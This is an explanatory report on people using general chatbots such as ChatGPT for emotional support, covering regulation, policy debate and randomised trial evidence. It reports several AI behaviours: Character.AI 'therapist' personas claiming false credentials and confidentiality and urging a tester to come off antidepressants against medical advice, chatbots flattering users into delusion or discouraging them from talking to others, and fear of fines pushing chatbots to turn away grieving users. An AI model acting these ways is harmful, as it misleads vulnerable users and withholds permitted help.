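In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention largely from the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements. A company that sells a chatbot for depression may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for general use, including writing and coding, so ChatGPT usually falls outside these rules even when someone uses it for help with depression. The maker's stated purpose also matters under the EU's medical device regulation, and general-purpose software doesn't count as a device merely because someone uses it in healthcare.

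Balcombe and colleagues describe general chatbots as operating in a "regulatory blind spot". The rules can give them an advantage over products designed with more clinical care. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements. Clearance is still possible. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its product, which uses a language model to talk to patients and adjusts their medication within limits that a clinician sets.

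A general chatbot could lose its exemption if its maker began advertising it as a treatment. In November 2025, the FDA's advisers discussed how to distinguish companion chatbots from mental health chatbots, but the agency has not set a general rule for chatbots that people use as therapists without the maker's encouragement.

### What the psychologists' advisory and the federal inquiry cover

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, issued a health advisory on wellness apps and generative AI chatbots, including general-purpose ones. It advises people not to rely on either for psychotherapy or psychological treatment (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026, *No license required*). The advisory has no legal force, and its warning about treatment gives little guidance to someone who wants help planning a week.

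The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots that act as companions, with particular attention to children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on young people and what they do with the conversations. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Some of the companies make general-purpose chatbots, but the inquiry was not about adults who use them for coaching.

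In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 US states and territories wrote to the major AI companies about chatbots that flatter users into delusion and about what chatbots tell children. Texas had already begun investigating whether Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI were misleadingly marketed as mental health tools.

### Whether to restrict this use

Restrictions are easiest to justify for chatbots that claim to be professionals. Hengesbach and Winters, who work for two consumer groups, tested five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. Two eventually gave the tester a personalised plan for coming off antidepressants, and one of these urged the tester to follow it instead of the doctor's advice. All five said the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data. States license therapists partly because people in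 distress can't easily judge who is competent, and that reason applies at least as strongly to a chatbot that invents its qualifications.

Opponents of bans worry about people with no other source of help. Hengesbach and Winters themselves cite an estimate of 1,600 Americans with anxiety or depression for every available provider. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be acting too early and denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. That argument assumes safety and effectiveness, which trials still have to establish for each product, but a ban also makes it harder for a good product to reach the people it could help.

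Banning therapy chatbots does some good for users who find a human therapist instead. But people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a therapist or get an appointment seem more likely to switch to ChatGPT. They would then be using a product that wasn't designed for mental health, and the state would have lost the chance to set conditions for the therapy chatbot they used before. Utah avoids some of this problem by letting mental health chatbots operate under rules about privacy and disclosure.

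Extending the bans to general chatbots would close the gap but create a worse problem. A company facing a $10,000 fine for anything resembling therapy would have good reason to make its chatbot turn away everyone who mentioned grief or a bad marriage, including people who only wanted to talk. Rules against false credentials and false promises of confidentiality don't have this drawback, because nobody benefits from believing false claims, such as that Emilie has a medical licence.

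## Whether people end up better or worse off

The case for restricting or using chatbots for emotional support depends partly on how people fare afterwards. Most users say the conversations help them, but that doesn't show how they would have fared without a chatbot.

### What to compare a chatbot with

Whether using a chatbot leaves someone better or worse off depends partly on what they would have done instead. Suppose a man spends an hour telling ChatGPT about his separation. Without it, he might have seen a counsellor, phoned his sister, opened a therapy app or lain awake. The hour could easily do him more good than lying awake and less than phoning his sister.

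For someone thinking of giving up a counsellor, the closest evidence comes from de Haan and colleagues' trial of managers, in which only the human coaches had a clear effect. UBC's trial is the closest for someone who could talk to a friend instead. Texting a fellow student eased loneliness, while using a chatbot eased it no more than writing a one-sentence daily journal.

A health service deciding what to recommend would want to know whether a purpose-built chatbot works better than ChatGPT. A person with no other help is choosing between a chatbot and nothing, so even a small benefit is worth having.

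Some studies have no comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Within 10 weeks, their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations, a large improvement. But people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* shows why a comparison group matters. The researchers randomly gave some London patients the chatbot Wysa while they waited for therapy from the National Health Service. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it. If the researchers had followed only the Wysa users, they would have credited the chatbot with the whole change. The comparison is still uncertain, because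 they lost contact with 30 of the 76 patients.

The choice of control condition can bias a trial in either direction. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, warn that a dull control can make a chatbot look better than it is. Part of the benefit may come from attention, novelty or the expectation of improvement, which a leaflet or a waiting list doesn't provide. A control that is itself helpful can hide a chatbot's real benefit.

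### One conversation with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested personal advice from a general chatbot. In July 2025, the researchers assigned 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, to nine groups. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

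People in eight groups talked to the model about a personal problem with their health, work or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model was told to put safety first, whether it was told to give specific advice, and whether it received the person's details and questionnaire answers. A ninth group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

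Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. An automated grader rated the stakes of the advice by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People were about as willing to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and more than 60% followed it even when they were high or very high.

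These figures are self-reported. Some people may have wanted to please the researchers, and others may have been advised to do what they already planned. Still, people evidently treat a chatbot's advice as something to act on, so the quality of that advice matters.

Following the advice didn't seem to make people happier. The researchers combined ten measures of mood, health and well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

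The early dip isn't necessarily evidence against the chatbot. Talking about hobbies temporarily cheered people up, which talking about a failing marriage rarely does, even with a good counsellor. Well-being is also only one possible benefit. Someone who follows advice to have a mole examined may feel no happier three weeks later but still be much better off.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't. But this was equally true of people who had received advice about hobbies, so the difference may be due more to the kind of person who acts on suggestions than to the advice.

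The researchers also looked for individuals who got worse. In each of the nine groups, about 6–8% of people moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, or worsened by at least two points on a short questionnaire. These similar rates don't show that discussing problems with a chatbot harmed anyone, but they don't rule it out. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so by a rough calculation the true rates could differ by around three percentage points without the trial detecting it.

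GPT-4o rarely gave dangerous advice. A second model checked every reply before the participant saw it and made GPT-4o replace any it flagged as harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies, the researchers judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The filter was trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. Their agreement on what was harmful was only slight to fair, although the researchers removed the least consistent ratings.

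ChatGPT users don't have this filter, so the trial tested a safer arrangement than the usual one. Each participant had one conversation, and the trial did not recruit people in crisis. Most importantly, every participant talked to a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues showed that discussing a problem with GPT-4o was no better for later well-being than discussing hobbies with it, but without a group that didn't use a chatbot, they couldn't show whether either kind of conversation helped or harmed people.

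### Four weeks of daily conversations

One conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics. They also adjusted the chatbot's model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged a relationship with the user.

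Warmer versions of the chatbot improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but the effect faded over the weeks. At the end of the month, people who used the warm versions had no better emotional or social health than those who used the cold ones. People who discussed emotional matters had worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That difference is tiny, but it is surprising that the personal conversations didn't lead to better emotional health than the political ones.

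To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, the researchers compared participants with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. After a month, people who had discussed their feelings daily were doing about as well as this comparison group, while those who had discussed politics were doing slightly better. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something more useful. However, they didn't randomly assign people to daily or single conversations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

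Like the trial by MIT and OpenAI, this one had no group without a chatbot, and its participants chatted on a set schedule. Someone who opens ChatGPT only on bad nights might benefit more from each conversation, or come to depend on the chatbot more.

### ChatGPT as a treatment for low mood

A smaller trial did include people who received no chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, recruited 185 English-speaking adults and analysed 147. For three weeks, 44 used ChatMind, a chatbot built for therapy, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. ChatMind asked people about a problem, then led them towards a small step that might improve it. Both chatbot groups were told to complete nine sessions.

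On a 27-point depression scale, the ChatGPT group improved by 2.5 points more than the group without a chatbot, and the ChatMind group by 2.7 points more. Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians usually consider meaningful for a patient. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, general well-being or scores on a second depression scale that also covered daily functioning. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure.

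This result is encouraging for ChatGPT, but the evidence is weak. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot in advance and didn't correct it for the number of tests. Participants knew which group they were in, and most had a favourable view of AI therapy. People in the questionnaire group may have felt disappointed, which could have made the chatbots look better.

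Many people also left the trial. According to the paper's text, 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, but a table lists 52% of all participants as dropouts, including 66% of the ChatMind group and 47% of the ChatGPT group. By either count, more than a third of participants did not finish. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to stay, and those who had found the chatbot useless may have been the most likely to leave.

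A larger trial found less favourable results for ChatGPT. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to spend 28 days using Nancy (a chatbot built for counselling), using ChatGPT, reading an e-book about mental health, or on a waiting list.

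On the same 27-point scale, Nancy's users did better than ChatGPT's users by 2.1 points, the waiting-list group by 3.0 and the e-book group by 5.8. Subtracting these figures suggests that ChatGPT's users did about 0.9 points better than the waiting-list group and 3.7 points better than the e-book group.

| ChatGPT compared with | Kuta and colleagues, 3 weeks | Zhu and colleagues, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
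| No chatbot | 2.5 points better | About 0.8 points better (by subtraction) |
| A purpose-built chatbot | 0.2 points worse, not significant | 2.1 points worse |
| An e-book | Not tested | About 3.7 points better (by subtraction) |

In Zhu and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT looks fairly effective compared with the e-book but barely effective compared with the waiting list. People given the e-book did almost three points worse than people on the waiting list, who received nothing, even though the book was meant to help. They may have been disappointed not to get a chatbot, or the groups may have differed by chance. A report that compared ChatGPT only with the e-book would have made the chatbot look like a useful treatment.

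Nancy's advantage suggests that specialised training can help, even though users rated the two chatbots about equally empathetic. Kuta and colleagues found no such advantage for ChatMind, but their trial was too small to detect a modest one.

### Why results from therapy chatbots don't carry over

Purpose-built chatbots have a better record in trials, which people sometimes cite as evidence that "AI therapy" works. The best-known is Therabot, which a Dartmouth team tested on people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes significant improvements in the symptoms of its 106 users. The Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental health research, notes that the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show whether Therabot works better than an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT.

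Benefits also vary by problem. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports a moderate improvement in depression (0.40 standard deviations) across ten trials with 1,301 people, but practically no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight trials with 1,161 people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), students with the well-being app Flourish felt more positive and less lonely after six weeks than students on a waiting list, but no less depressed, anxious or stressed. Three of the researchers have ties to the app's maker.

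The strongest result comes from a trial in Mexico, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). The researchers offered an app called Mindsurf to a random half of 1,964 women in psychological distress, while the other half had to wait for it. Over six months, the mental health of the women offered the app improved by about 0.3 standard deviations more than that of the women who waited. The researchers estimate that this is comparable to the effect of psychotherapy in some earlier studies.

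But Mindsurf differs from ChatGPT in ways that may explain its success. Its chatbot discusses only mental health and directs users to exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Mental health professionals read a sample of anonymised conversations, and another program checks for signs of acute distress. Most women stopped using the app long before the benefits faded. Only about 10% opened it in the final week, and the average woman used it for about four hours in total. Angelucci and colleagues think the women had learned habits, such as breathing exercises and a regular bedtime, that they kept up after they stopped using the app.

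ChatGPT can explain the same exercises, but it doesn't lead every distressed user through them and may instead keep a user talking about a problem. Studies of tools for managing stress without a clinician are even harder to apply to ChatGPT. *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management* (Reyes, Teo and Hartanto, 2026) covers 35 such studies. Only 11 were randomised trials, and the tools ranged from chatbots to stress monitors.

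### How an average can hide severe harm

A trial can find no average effect even if a chatbot seriously harms a few people. Suppose, for illustration, that a month of use makes one user in 1,000 severely depressed, adding 15 points to their score on the 27-point scale, and has no effect on the other 999. The average score would rise by 15/1,000, or 0.015 points. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the margin of error for ChatGPT's effect was about two points either way, more than 100 times that increase.

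If the other 999 users each improved by a tenth of a point, the average would still improve slightly. A developer could then truthfully report that users were better off on average, even though one in every 1,000 had become severely ill.

A small trial would probably not include anyone who comes to serious harm if such harm is rare. If the risk were one in 1,000, there would be a 94% chance (0.999^60) that none of 60 ChatGPT users came to serious harm. As a statistical rule of thumb, if nobody out of n people has a particular outcome, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For a trial of 2,302 people in which nobody had the outcome, that upper limit is about one in 770. A harm at that rate would affect more than a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

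Even when a trial includes severe cases, some would have happened without the chatbot. If two people in 1,000 had a crisis in an ordinary month and chatbot use raised this to three, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No trial of a general chatbot has come close to that size. Smaller trials can also miss rare benefits, such as a conversation that persuades someone not to attempt suicide.

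A trial's average result can hide harm to some participants, so it helps to also report how many become severely unwell. Angelucci and colleagues did this and found 27% fewer cases of severe depression and 14% fewer of severe anxiety among the women offered the app. This is good evidence that the app didn't make many women severely ill, though it could still have harmed a few.

Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern seen in some forms of addiction. About 23% showed it, although average well-being hardly changed. They estimate that one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version rather than a cold one. When people also discussed emotional matters rather than politics, the estimate was one in 11. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", but the pattern is a possible sign of dependence,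 not an illness or injury.

Harm may also be concentrated among people who are already unwell. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support. About 75% said the conversations were often helpful, and 3% said they were often harmful. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported the same benefits as the others, but they relied on the chatbot more and had more harmful experiences with it.

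Just over half of the sample said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Of the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 reported at least one of these. The survey can't show that the chatbots made these people worse. Very unwell people may write messages that are more likely to produce bad replies, as some simulated users did in tests.

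### When no professional is available

The main argument for using a general chatbot is that many people can't get or can't afford anything better. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer countries, get minimally adequate treatment. Waits for mental health services average more than three months.

Some people also use chatbots when other help is hard to reach. Women in the Mexican trial began 37% of their sessions between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., when few clinics are open. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, 32% of those surveyed had no professional or peer available at the time.

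For these people, the fair comparison is between using a chatbot and getting no help. The two trials that allow this comparison suggest that ChatGPT may lower depression scores by between one and two and a half points over a few weeks. That is a modest benefit, but a chatbot costs little or nothing and is available immediately. Neither trial tested whether ChatGPT helps someone in a crisis, when a mistake would matter most.

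However, lack of access doesn't explain all of this use. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. When asked why they used AI, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 31% said professional help was too expensive, and 29% said they couldn't get it soon enough. The share receiving care is probably lower among users in general, because almost everyone surveyed had a diagnosis, which usually requires seeing a professional.

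Comparing a chatbot with no support doesn't make sense for people who already have a therapist. The risk for them is that they tell only the chatbot about their worst distress, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

### Whether relief delays treatment

Critics of the access argument usually reply that a chatbot may make people comfortable enough to put off getting help. The woman who wanted a stricter schedule might sleep a little better after a few calming conversations and cancel her doctor's appointment. If she has depression or an underactive thyroid, it could then go untreated for months.

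Whether such a delay outweighs the relief depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose, again for illustration, that a chatbot lowers someone's depression score by 2.5 points for as long as they use it, and that therapy lowers it by 6 points from the day it starts. If they would have started therapy after one month without the chatbot, they would have had 11 months of a 6-point improvement over a year, or 66 "point-months" of relief.

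If the chatbot leads them to start therapy three months later, they get four months of relief at 2.5 points and eight months at 6, for a total of 58 point-months. They end up worse off, though they felt better in the first month. With these numbers, any delay longer than about three weeks loses more relief from therapy than the chatbot provides. But for someone who would never have gone to therapy, the chatbot provides 30 point-months of relief instead of none.

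The best trial evidence on whether people delay seeking professional help is reassuring, but it comes from a purpose-built app. In Mexico, women with access to Mindsurf were 35% more likely than the others to have seen a therapist in the previous month (roughly 20% versus 15%). The difference was concentrated among women who had been in moderate or severe distress. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made their symptoms manageable enough for them to seek therapy, or made therapy more useful to them. The app could refer women to online therapists, but only four contacted one that way.

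ChatGPT could have the same effect or the opposite one. Mindsurf's users had signed up for mental health support, and almost a third had seen a therapist in the year before the trial. But someone who drifts from planning a working week into talking about despair may never think they need treatment. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 28% of people said they used AI partly because they didn't think their problem was serious enough for professional help. A chatbot might correct that judgement, or confirm it by treating the problem as ordinary stress.

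KFF found that 42% of adults who used AI for mental health later saw a professional, but that figure doesn't show whether AI delayed care. Some of the other 58% may not have needed a professional, and nobody knows how many people in either group would have seen one sooner without AI. To measure delay, researchers would have to record when people's symptoms began and when they first sought care, and compare similar people with and without a chatbot.

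Telling users to see a professional may not stop them from putting it off. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of respondents said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, but those who received such suggestions more often were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional afterwards. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. People who already had a trusted friend may have received more of these suggestions, so the chatbot's advice may not explain the difference.

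Some people also have reasons for avoiding treatment that a referral doesn't address. About one in five were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, feared that nobody would look after him if the participant had to go into hospital. A chatbot that asked what was stopping this person from seeking help, instead of only repeating its advice to do so, could help them look for someone to care for him.
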